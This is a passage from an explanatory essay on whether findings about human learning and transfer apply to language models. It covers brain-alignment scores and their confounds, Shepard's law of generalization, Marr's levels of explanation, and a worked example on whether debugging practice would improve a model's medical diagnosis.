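Here y holds the voxel's responses, X holds the model's vectors with one row per item, and Xw is the prediction. The first term is the squared error. The second term keeps the weights w small, and α sets how strongly. Without this penalty, 1,600 weights could fit 1,000 responses perfectly, including the noise.

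The correlation in the fourth step is the brain score. Some researchers report a share of variance instead:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the encoding model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 4 and the encoding model gives 3, R² is 0.25.

A brain never responds in quite the same way twice, so no model can predict its responses perfectly. Researchers often divide a model's score by an estimate of the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, and his best model scored 0.65 after dividing by it. Before the division, its correlation was about 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variance in the recordings. Most of the rest may be noise, but a high brain score can come from a small part of the signal.

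### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, doesn't fit any weights. The researcher measures how differently a system responds to each pair of items, puts the results in a table, does the same for another system, and correlates the tables:

RSA score = correlation of d₁(i, j) with d₂(i, j) over all pairs of items i and j

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two systems. This lets researchers compare a brain scan with the vectors in a computer program, even though the two have no units in common.

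Suppose a café has two programs that measure how similar its drinks are, based on the spoonfuls of sugar and lemon juice in each. One compares amounts, using the straight-line distance between drinks on a graph of sugar against lemon. The other compares proportions, using the angle between the lines from the graph's origin to each drink.

| Drinks (sugar, lemon) | Difference in amounts | Difference in proportions |
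|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (5, 1) | 1.0 | 3° |
| (1, 4) and (1, 5) | 1.0 | 3° |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 4.2 | 62° |
| (4, 1) and (1, 5) | 5.0 | 65° |
| (5, 1) and (1, 4) | 5.0 | 65° |
| (5, 1) and (1, 5) | 5.7 | 67° |

The two columns of differences correlate at 0.99. Someone who saw only the tables might conclude that the programs work in the same way.

### The results that started the argument

The most cited study of this kind is Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). As Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, it compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, predicted the recordings best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that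 prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Transformers with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself makes a network's processing more like the brain's.

These claims would matter for transfer. If people learned language by predicting words, as a model does in pretraining, people and models would share a learning method as well as its outcome.

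### How much simple features explain

Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings and traced much of the success to how Schrimpf and colleagues had split the data into training and test sets. Brain signals drift slowly. For example, a participant who gets drowsy during one passage may respond weakly to all its sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the data before splitting it, so sentences from one passage could end up in both sets. An encoding model could then learn the level of the signal during a passage from the training sentences and predict the test sentences without using their meaning.

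To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no language in it. It gives neighboring sentences in a passage similar codes and gives different passages unrelated codes. They then calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's score the baseline could account for:

share explained = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of baseline) / (R² of GPT-2 XL)

If GPT-2 XL alone reaches 0.10, the baseline 0.09 and the two together 0.11, the baseline accounts for 80% of what GPT-2 XL explains.

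| Recordings | Participants | Share of GPT-2 XL's score that the baseline explains |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI while reading short passages | 10 | Over 80% |
| Electrodes on the brain while reading sentences | 5 | Over 50% |
| fMRI while listening to stories | 5 | Nearly 100% |

When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories for the test, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so drift was not the whole explanation. The stricter test also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL matched the brain best in the passage data, from the early and late layers to the middle ones. GPT-style models lost their consistent advantage over other designs, including recurrent networks and transformers that read in both directions.

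The high scores of untrained networks have a simpler explanation too. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) predicted the passage data from only the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. This worked better than any combination that included an untrained GPT-2 XL. An untrained network happens to encode both length and position. Its first layer makes the numbers in each token's vector slightly positive on average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the sentence's length. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. The untrained network's score is therefore no evidence that the transformer design is like the brain.

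For the trained GPT-2 XL, sentence length, sentence position and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the score on this dataset. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. Hadidi and colleagues confirmed that models that use context consistently beat fixed word vectors, and noted that many other studies avoid shuffled data and control for simple confounds. Models do predict something about brain responses to language, but much less than one would think from the 100% in the original study.

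### Stricter tests in 2026

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that a prediction score is not enough and sets four requirements for calling a model aligned with the brain. Its features must predict recordings better than simple baselines and scrambled versions of the same features do. Its pattern of matches across brain areas must resemble the pattern that the areas have with one another. Removing one ingredient, such as information about sentence boundaries, must damage the matching predictions more than others. Finally, the model's score must come reasonably close to the score that one set of brain recordings achieves on another. The test, L-PACT, combines them in a product:

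G = g₁ g₂ g₃ g₄ c ρ

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The g's stand for the four requirements, c for whether the result survives the scrambled controls, and ρ for whether it replicates. One failure makes G zero, so an excellent prediction score can't make up for a failure elsewhere.

Jia applied L-PACT to small language models and recordings from 30 people in three datasets. None of the 146 combined comparisons met any of the four requirements. In every case, a control did at least as well as the real model features. The controls included the model's own features shifted in time and random numbers that drifted as slowly as the real features. To check that a pass was possible, Jia planted an artificial signal, which met all four requirements.

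Jia also acknowledges that the largest model had only 1.7 billion weights, that the analysis used data others had already processed, and that strict controls can remove genuine information about language along with the confounds. The result is also weaker because only 35 of the 414 prediction tests had a positive correlation with brain activity even before any comparison with controls, although other researchers routinely find positive scores. In the podcast recordings, even one listener's brain failed the pattern requirement when Jia compared it with another's. The 146 failures are therefore better evidence about these data and methods than about language models in general.

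Vision research supports the pattern requirement more firmly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that the pattern of matches across visual areas is highly stable from person to person, but that even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce it. Models that looked equivalent on the usual score differed sharply in how well they reproduced it.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested what the score reflects. They used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French for about an hour and a half. They predicted activity in 416 brain regions from BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, and from FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages.

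The brain regions that BERT predicted well barely changed from layer to layer. If its successive layers corresponded to successive stages of processing in the brain, different layers should have predicted different regions best. BERT also didn't consistently predict brain activity better than FastText, even though only BERT can tell a river bank from a savings bank. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prediction score mostly reflects information about words and meanings that stays intact through the network. Averaging the signal over whole regions may have hidden finer differences between layers.

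*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) fits this interpretation. It compared seven models on three languages and found that a model's match with the brain depended on the languages it was mainly trained on, not on the type of language.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, propose abstraction as a more specific cause of the similarity. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each model layer, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, though it takes up three-dimensional space. In language models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where the network builds abstract features such as grammatical structure. The brain recordings came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of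 stories in a scanner and nine people with electrodes on the brain who heard a half-hour podcast.

Across the layers of six language models, intrinsic dimension correlated with brain score at 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes. A layer's error in predicting the next word correlated less strongly with brain score, at −0.63 and −0.31. The last layer was always best at predicting the next word, but the layer that best matched the brain was 40% to 70% of the way through the network. Fine-tuning models to predict brain responses raised their layers' intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning those layers contained.

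Yang and colleagues found no such relationship with intrinsic dimension. They used different models and far less data per person, so the disagreement may not last. Both studies found, however, that next-word prediction doesn't explain why some layers match the brain better than others. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) also found that brain scores and next-word prediction depend on different parts of the preceding text. So the claim that would have helped the sharing premise most, that brains and models match because both learn by predicting words, now has the least support.

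### Why different learners might converge

There is good reason to expect even very different learners to resemble each other somewhat. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues) holds that networks converge on one statistical model of the world as they grow and improve. Cats resemble dogs more than trucks in photographs, sentences and daily life, so a system that learns from any of these should represent cats as more like dogs than trucks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) extends this hypothesis to people. If brains also represent that world, larger and more broadly trained models should resemble brains more closely.

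A review of 25 fMRI studies concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis, but the evidence is mixed. One study found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that the benefit of size shrank or reversed, because larger models have longer vectors, which give the encoding model more numbers to predict from. Instruction training improved scores by an average of 6% in one study and made no significant difference in another that controlled for size.

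The better evidence comes from studies whose results simple confounds are unlikely to explain. Ryskina and colleagues used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each as a sentence, a cloud of related words and a picture. Some brain areas responded similarly to a concept in all three forms. Fifteen models predicted activity better in these areas, even in those that responded only weakly to language. Sentence length can't explain a response to a picture, and slow drift is unlikely to line up with the same concepts in three separate scanning sessions.

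Parra applied the same procedure to 19 transformers trained on text and three trained on protein sequences, and the match with the brain disappeared for the protein models. Generic properties of transformers are therefore not enough to produce the match. But this control is weaker than it seems, because a model trained only on proteins contains little information about English words for an encoding model to use, however similar its computations are to the brain's.

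*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that a model's successive layers tend to match the brain's response at successive moments after each word. The ordering became clearer with larger models and longer contexts, and it correlated with brain scores at 0.54. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared families of six models, each specialized in one domain, and found that they better matched the brain systems for their own domains.

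In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, then compared them with matched models on more than 200 language tasks. The altered models did substantially worse. Whatever lets a model predict brain activity also seems to help it understand language, which would be odd if brain scores reflected only sentence length and drift.

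In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that separately trained systems converge. They describe a program that matched images to category names without any paired examples and got 51% right on ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. But they reject the conclusion that such systems have found a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure could come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that shape all the data. For a language model, the simplest explanation may be that people wrote its training text. A network that learns which words people use together will pick up some of the categories people think in, whatever its method of learning.

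### Similar representations and different transfer

Even if a model and a person represented the meanings of sentences in nearly the same way, that could support only the sharing premise, and only for causes that have to do with how people represent things. It doesn't bear on the finding premise or the cause premise, because brain scores don't measure whether people transfer little or why.

Most of the proposed causes of weak human transfer, such as the failure to search for remote connections, are not of that kind. Reliance on specialized knowledge comes closest, but the participants in these studies listened to stories or read simple sentences. The researchers didn't teach them a specialized skill such as chess and scan them again to see what had changed.

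The argument can be stronger if learning a new task only means learning to read an answer off representations that stay fixed. For a common family of learning rules, the learner's answer to a new item x is then

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the practised items, k measures how similar the learner's representations of two items are, and the c's depend on the practised items and their correct answers. Two learners with the same learning rule and exactly the same k for every pair of items will generalize in the same way. In that case, similar representations would determine how far practice transfers.

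But RSA measures k only on the items the researcher chose, and its score is a correlation, so a high score doesn't require an exact match. Suppose the café owner tells both programs that customers like the drink with 4 spoonfuls of sugar and 1 of lemon, then asks about one with 12 of sugar and 3 of lemon. The program that compares proportions treats the two drinks as identical and predicts that customers will like the new one. The program that compares amounts places the new drink further from the old one than any of the sour drinks are, so it doesn't make that prediction. The programs' tables correlated at 0.99 on the original drinks, yet they transfer the same lesson differently. Adding the new drink lowers the correlation to 0.36.

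This example simplifies one from Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their example, two systems that compared objects in quite different ways had highly correlated tables for birds and bicycles but not for dogs and airplanes. They also found misleadingly high scores with real recordings from people and monkeys. This is a serious difficulty for transfer, because a far-transfer task is by definition unlike the tasks used to compare the two systems.

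Learning also changes representations in both people and networks, so neither learner keeps k fixed. Their learning rules may differ too, and brain scores barely distinguish between rules, since models trained to predict the next word, fill in missing words or transcribe speech can all predict brain activity. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions, although Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that shuffled the data. If the result holds up, we can infer almost nothing from a brain score about how much experience a model needed.

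Nor do similar representations guarantee similar answers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed networks that compute

output = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₁x is the internal representation. Two networks can share W₁ and have opposite signs throughout W₂. Their representations are then identical for every input, but wherever one answers yes, the other answers no. Conversely, doubling one internal number and halving the weights that read it changes the representation and leaves every answer the same. Braun and colleagues add that networks which must tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom. Brains are noisy, so a resemblance to a brain may be more informative than these examples suggest about which task a network performs. It would still not show how the network came to perform it.

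The same inference can go wrong for vision networks. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out that researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of human vision, even though they fail to account for the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

Encoding models have a related weakness. As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains, a good score shows that a layer contains information relevant to brain activity in an easily readable form. It doesn't show which parts of the layer carry that information or that the model uses it. In Gong's memory test, models kept making mistakes even though their internal vectors held enough information to avoid them. A person and a model could therefore hold the same information about two subjects but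 differ in whether they apply what they know about one to the other.

### Evidence that would carry a finding over

A forecaster who wants to apply a human finding to a model needs evidence about the behavior in question. One kind is matched errors. Suppose a person and a model each solve 80% of a set of transfer problems. By chance alone, they would both succeed or both fail on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Their agreement beyond chance is

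κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 90% of the problems, κ is 0.69, which suggests that the same things make problems hard for both. If they agree on 68%, κ is zero, and their equal scores are a coincidence.

The researcher should make this comparison without first adjusting the model to fit human answers. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) linearly adjusted 20 vision models to fit 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from each model in turn and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had produced them. Sometimes a different model fitted best. If this can happen when the model that produced the judgments is among the candidates, the model that best fits human judgments may work quite differently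 from people.

Matched learning curves are more direct evidence about transfer. A researcher trains people and copies of a model on one puzzle, then measures how much less practice each needs on others. A model may need a hundred times as many examples as a person, so the useful comparison is the proportion of practice saved. If people save half the practice on a similar puzzle and none on a very different one, a matching model would too. Holton and colleagues' plant experiment is a rare example of such a match, but its networks were tiny, so a forecaster would want to see the same result in a pretrained language model.

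The most persuasive evidence would come from changing the suspected cause in both people and models. In Gick and Holyoak's tumor problem, for example, many people needed a hint before they noticed that the story of the general applied. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the story, give it the tumor problem without the story, and then add the same hint. If the hint helped the model about as much as it helps people, that would support applying both the human finding and its explanation to models. If the model solved the problem without the hint, or failed with it, the human explanation would not apply.

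Models make such experiments easy. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models somewhat as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems they can perturb. Merlin and Toneva perturbed models' brain alignment, but they measured language skills, not transfer. A researcher could test whether brain alignment is related to transfer by giving Merlin and Toneva's altered models and the matched ones the same narrow practice and comparing how far it carried over. If the altered models transferred less, brain scores would have some bearing on transfer. It would still be unclear whether the unaltered models transfer as little as people do.

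A finding about people could also apply only partly to models. Suppose earlier training halved the practice that both people and a model needed on closely related puzzles, but reduced the practice needed on distant puzzles only for the model. A forecaster could then use the human figures for near transfer, but she would have to measure far transfer in the model itself.

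## Human evidence that does not depend on how the learner is built

A human finding usually carries over to a network only if what caused it in humans is also present in the network. Some human evidence is an exception. When a person does something, we learn that it is physically possible, regardless of how people are built. And when a pattern in human learning comes from the task or the world, other learners who face the same task should show it too.

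### What a human achievement proves

A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours of lessons is an existence proof, an example that settles whether something is possible. Write c(ℓ, E) for the competence that learner ℓ reaches with experience E. The best that any learner could do with that experience is

C(E) = max c(ℓ, E), over all physically possible learners ℓ

The teenager is one of the possible learners, so her result alone sets a lower bound on C(E). Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants connected the general's story with the tumor problem without a hint, which shows that a physical learner can do so.

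E has to include everything the learner brought to the task. The teenager had sixteen years of seeing and moving before her ten hours of lessons, and she inherited a genome shaped by evolution. Even so, humans can learn with very little data and energy. A 20-year-old speaks fluently after encountering about one word for every 100,000 tokens in Motif 3's training set. Her brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, a third of the electricity an average American household uses in one year. So fluent language does not, in principle, require trillions of tokens.

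That doesn't show a developer how to manage with fewer. C(E) is a maximum over every possible learner, and transformers trained by gradient descent are only some of them. The small models that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million words still performed at chance on yes/no questions that most five-year-olds get right. A human example also doesn't show that a computer could do the same at a reasonable cost, though most AI researchers assume that computers can reproduce whatever matters in a brain.

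Soares's moon landing example has the same limits. The learner was a whole society, with schools, libraries and centuries of accumulated physics, so its success is no evidence that training a system on enough tasks will give it similar breadth.

Human failure also doesn't show that something is impossible. If nobody has ever managed it, c is low for the people who tried, but C may be much higher. For example, no person plays chess as well as AlphaZero. Likewise, a few weeks of memory training did almost nothing for people's reasoning, but that doesn't limit how much fine-tuning can improve a model's.

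The ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate both mistakes in forecasting model performance from human scores. People solved every game when the best models could solve almost none, which showed that the games could be solved with little practice. Forecasts that treated the gap as a limit on models were wrong within six months. The human scores were also no reason to expect models to catch up soon, even though they did.

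One person with a competence proves that the competence is possible, but transfer is harder to prove by example. Emanuel Lasker mastered both chess and algebra, but we can't tell from his life alone whether one helped with the other. Finding out takes an experiment with a comparison group, though one sound experiment with a clear gain would be enough to prove that transfer is possible.

### What no learner can transfer

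Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that transfer depends on shared elements partly applies to neural networks as well as people, because it is partly a fact about tasks. Suppose a clerk memorizes a thousand telephone numbers in Lyon and then has to guess numbers in Osaka. If the telephone companies assign numbers at random, no learner of any design can use the Lyon numbers to guess the Osaka ones.

In general, let K be everything a learner could pick up from task A. If

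p(y | x, K) = p(y | x)

for every question x and answer y in task B, then knowing K does not improve the best possible guess. This is a ceiling on transfer for a learner who already makes full use of what she knows. Other learners can still gain. The clerk might get better at filling in the answer sheet, and the model that trained on logic puzzles started to check its work, which helped with mathematics it partly knew already.

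Shared structure makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. "A is B" and "B is A" have the same content, yet models fine-tuned on one often could not use the other.

### Shepard's law

The psychologist Roger Shepard made the boldest claim about a pattern common to all learners. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a key of one color will also peck at similar colors, and less often as the difference grows. Shepard measured how far a response spreads between items i and j with

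g = √(pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ / (pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ))

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the learner gives j the response it learned for i. If a pigeon pecks 80% of the time at the color it trained on and 20% of the time at the other, whichever color came first, g is 0.25.

Earlier researchers had compared generalization with physical differences, such as wavelength, and found no common rule. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, used psychological distance instead. He placed items on a map so that those the learner treats as similar lie close together. Generalization then fell along much the same curve in every case:

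g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance on the map and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The curve fitted people's responses to shapes, speech sounds and Morse code, and both people's and pigeons' responses to colors. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000) found it in bees that had learned a place's distance and direction from a landmark. The method of drawing the map assumes that similarity falls with distance, so only the shape of the curve is a discovery.

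Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990), summarize Shepard's explanation. Imagine a forager who eats a berry and falls ill. Berries of that kind occupy some stretch of the color scale, but she doesn't know how wide it is or where it begins. If the stretch has width s, it can lie in a range of positions s long and still include her berry. In s − d of that range it also includes a berry at distance d. If p(s) is the probability of each width, the chance that the second berry is harmful too is

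g(d) = Σ p(s)(s − d) / Σ p(s)s

where the upper sum covers only widths greater than d. Suppose the stretch is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units wide. Then g is 4/7 (0.57) at a distance of 1, 2/7 (0.29) at 2 and 1/7 (0.14) at 3, so it roughly halves with each step, as an exponential would. Other reasonable assumptions about the widths give similar curves, and the one that assumes least gives an exact exponential.

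This argument depends on the world containing kinds of things with unknown boundaries, not on neurons, so Shepard thought the law should hold for intelligent beings anywhere. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) lists later explanations based on information theory, the length of computer programs, and efficient coding. The efficient coding explanation attributes the curve to limits on how much information a perceiver can handle. It therefore depends on a property of the learner, though every physical learner has some such limit.

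The original theory covers one known example and one new item. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001). Shepard and Kannappan expect the curve to move closer to the true boundary of the kind as examples accumulate. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples is therefore in a very different situation from the forager with one berry.

Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Another 2,406 people were told that the item in one picture had a made-up enzyme and judged how likely the item in the other was to have it. The table shows how much of the variance in these judgments each type of curve explained.

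| Judgment | Pictures | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Similarity | Fruits | 58% | 56% | 44% |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Enzyme | Animals | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Enzyme | Fruits | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| Enzyme | Vegetables | 20% | 19% | 18% |

Much of the unexplained variance is noise. For vegetables, two random halves of the enzyme ratings correlated at only 0.19. The exponential fit better than a straight line throughout, but barely better than a quadratic, so the data are stronger evidence for a curve that drops steeply and then levels off than for this exact formula. The enzyme judgments, which are closest to transfer, provide the weakest support.

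### Tests of the law on networks

The early network tests are not independent evidence for exponential generalization. Shepard and Kannappan's small network generalized exponentially, but they had built it with connection strengths that fell off exponentially. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* (1991) likewise reports approximately exponential generalization in a network whose way of representing items matched a special case of Shepard's theory.

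Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, trained an image network on about 3,000 pictures of animals, many of them camouflaged. They expected its response to fall steadily with distance from the center of each category. When they used the average position as the center, the response rose with distance for some pictures and fell for others. They then searched for a center that gave a steady fall, and found one. The test is weak because they could pick the center to suit the prediction, and a steady fall is a looser requirement than an exponential one.

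A result about confusion has better support. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, assume that a system can judge similarity only up to a certain distance. Let b be the average share of all items that lie within that distance of a given item. The system sees two items and then a third, and has to say which of the two is closer to it. In another task, the third item is a copy of one of the two, and the system has to say which. If items are spread evenly, the chances of success are

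closer item: ½ + b − b²

copied item: 1 − b/2

With b at 0.1, the system finds the closer item 59% of the time and the copied one 95% of the time. With b at 0.5, both figures are 75%. A system that detects more resemblances therefore confuses more items. Nurisso and colleagues report that a small network followed these curves closely as it learned, and that the same limits appeared in an image network and in large models that handle both pictures and text. People and networks may well share this pattern, which fits the interference between similar tasks in both. But the analysis assumes that similarity fades with distance, and it concerns telling items apart, not learning skills.

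None of these researchers trained a language model on one skill and measured its gains on others at increasing distances. Even if the law held for language models, a forecaster would know only the shape of the curve relating gains to distance. Distance depends on how the learner represents the skills, and a model may represent them differently from a person.

### The problem and the method

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the method, including how the system represents its inputs. The implementational level covers the physical machinery.

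A child adding with a pencil, a shopkeeper using an abacus and a pocket calculator all get the same answer for 7 + 5 as for 5 + 7. This is a fact about addition, so a researcher who had studied only children could safely predict that calculators would do the same. She might also find that children make most of their mistakes when they have to carry a digit. Those mistakes come from the child's method, so they don't help her predict the calculator's mistakes, which occur when a number is too long for the display.

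Shepard's derivation and the telephone example belong to the computational level. Most proposed causes of weak human transfer, such as a small working memory or the effort of searching for analogies, belong to the other two levels.

Conclusions about a learning problem apply to a learner only if it faces that problem, and a language model may not. The forager wants to avoid poison, while pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token. If most people who write about a berry are wrong about it, a model that predicts their text well will repeat the mistake.

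Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) review attempts to explain human thinking with large pretrained models in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They warn that a model can solve the same task as people by a different method. They also point out that models mostly learn from a fixed body of text, whereas children learn by interacting with people and things, and that the amount, kind and order of the material differ. Even if a model's scores improve in the same sequence as a child's, that is only a correlation. Stronger evidence would come from changing the training, for example the order of the data, and checking whether the sequence changes as a theory of development predicts.

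Shah and colleagues describe a match between people and one model as "at most, proof of possibility". The match shows that a learner without a brain can produce the human pattern, but not that people produce it in the same way.

### Failing a test for different reasons

People and models can also pass or fail the same test for different reasons. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), borrows Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on something. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

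Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar constraints, or adapting the task to each. Image networks had confidently labeled patterns of visual noise as objects such as crossword puzzles, which seemed bizarre, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people in one study had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Some differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing detectable from a million. Firestone took this as a real difference between people and those networks, which it was in 2020, but it was not a limit on networks in general. By 2026 the best models solved nearly all of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, many of which require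 comparing shapes.

The distinction matters for transfer because the remedy depends on why the learner failed. Many people who miss the tumor analogy succeed after a hint, so they had the knowledge but didn't think to use it. The models that Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned apparently stored many new facts in layers they didn't use for reasoning, so a hint might not help them. Comparing which problems each learner gets wrong can reveal such differences when overall scores do not.

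### From debugging to diagnosis

Suppose a developer plans to train a model intensively on software debugging and wants to know whether its medical diagnosis will improve.

Some doctors can program, so a single physical learner can have both skills, but this doesn't show that debugging made anyone a better doctor. If a medical school assigned students at random to a debugging course and they later diagnosed better than the other students, the result would prove that such transfer is possible. If they didn't, the developer would learn almost nothing about her model. Existence proofs can rule out the claim that the plan is hopeless, but they don't help her estimate the gain.

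She can learn more by comparing the tasks. A programmer and a doctor both start from a symptom, list possible causes, choose a test that separates them and revise the list:

p(cause | result) ∝ p(result | cause) × p(cause)

Debugging and medical diagnosis share a procedure, but bug reports don't contain the probabilities that diagnosis requires, such as how often thyroid disease causes fatigue. Some lessons from debugging may even do harm. A programmer can try ten fixes in an hour and undo each one, but a model that learned to work this way might order too many tests or treat patients too soon.

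As a rough approximation, suppose a diagnosis is correct only if the model reasons properly (probability q) and knows the relevant medicine (probability m), so its accuracy is q × m. Suppose also that debugging can improve q but not m.

| Model | q before | q after | m | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, knows medicine | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 56% | 68% |
| Careless, knows little medicine | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 21% | 26% |
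| Careful, knows medicine | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 76% | 80% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the structure of the tasks. Training on debugging helps most if the model knows medicine but reasons badly. A model that already reasons at length should gain little, however much debugging it does. Its accuracy could also fall if the training damages its medical knowledge.

Shepard's law suggests that the gains should be largest in other programming languages, smaller for car faults and smallest for diseases. But that order is based on what people consider similar. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed models' answers to questions unrelated to code, so similarity of subject can be a poor guide to what changes in a model.

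The developer therefore has to test the model itself. Before training, she should check its medical knowledge by asking for facts, and its reasoning by supplying the facts and asking for a diagnosis. She should then fine-tune one copy on debugging and another on solutions of the same length and style that involve no search for faults, such as careful translations. Both copies should diagnose new cases, written after she collected the training text, with and without a list of possible answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 76% to 80%, she would need about 1,700 cases per copy, or fewer if both copies answer the same ones.

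If both copies improve equally, the gain came from the style of the solutions, and she could get it with fewer resources. If only the debugging copy improves, she should check whether it now chooses better tests, because the two tasks share that skill. Repeating the experiment on a model with less medical knowledge would test the prediction that the gain shrinks with m. If it doesn't shrink, the model learned something from debugging that the comparison of the tasks left out.
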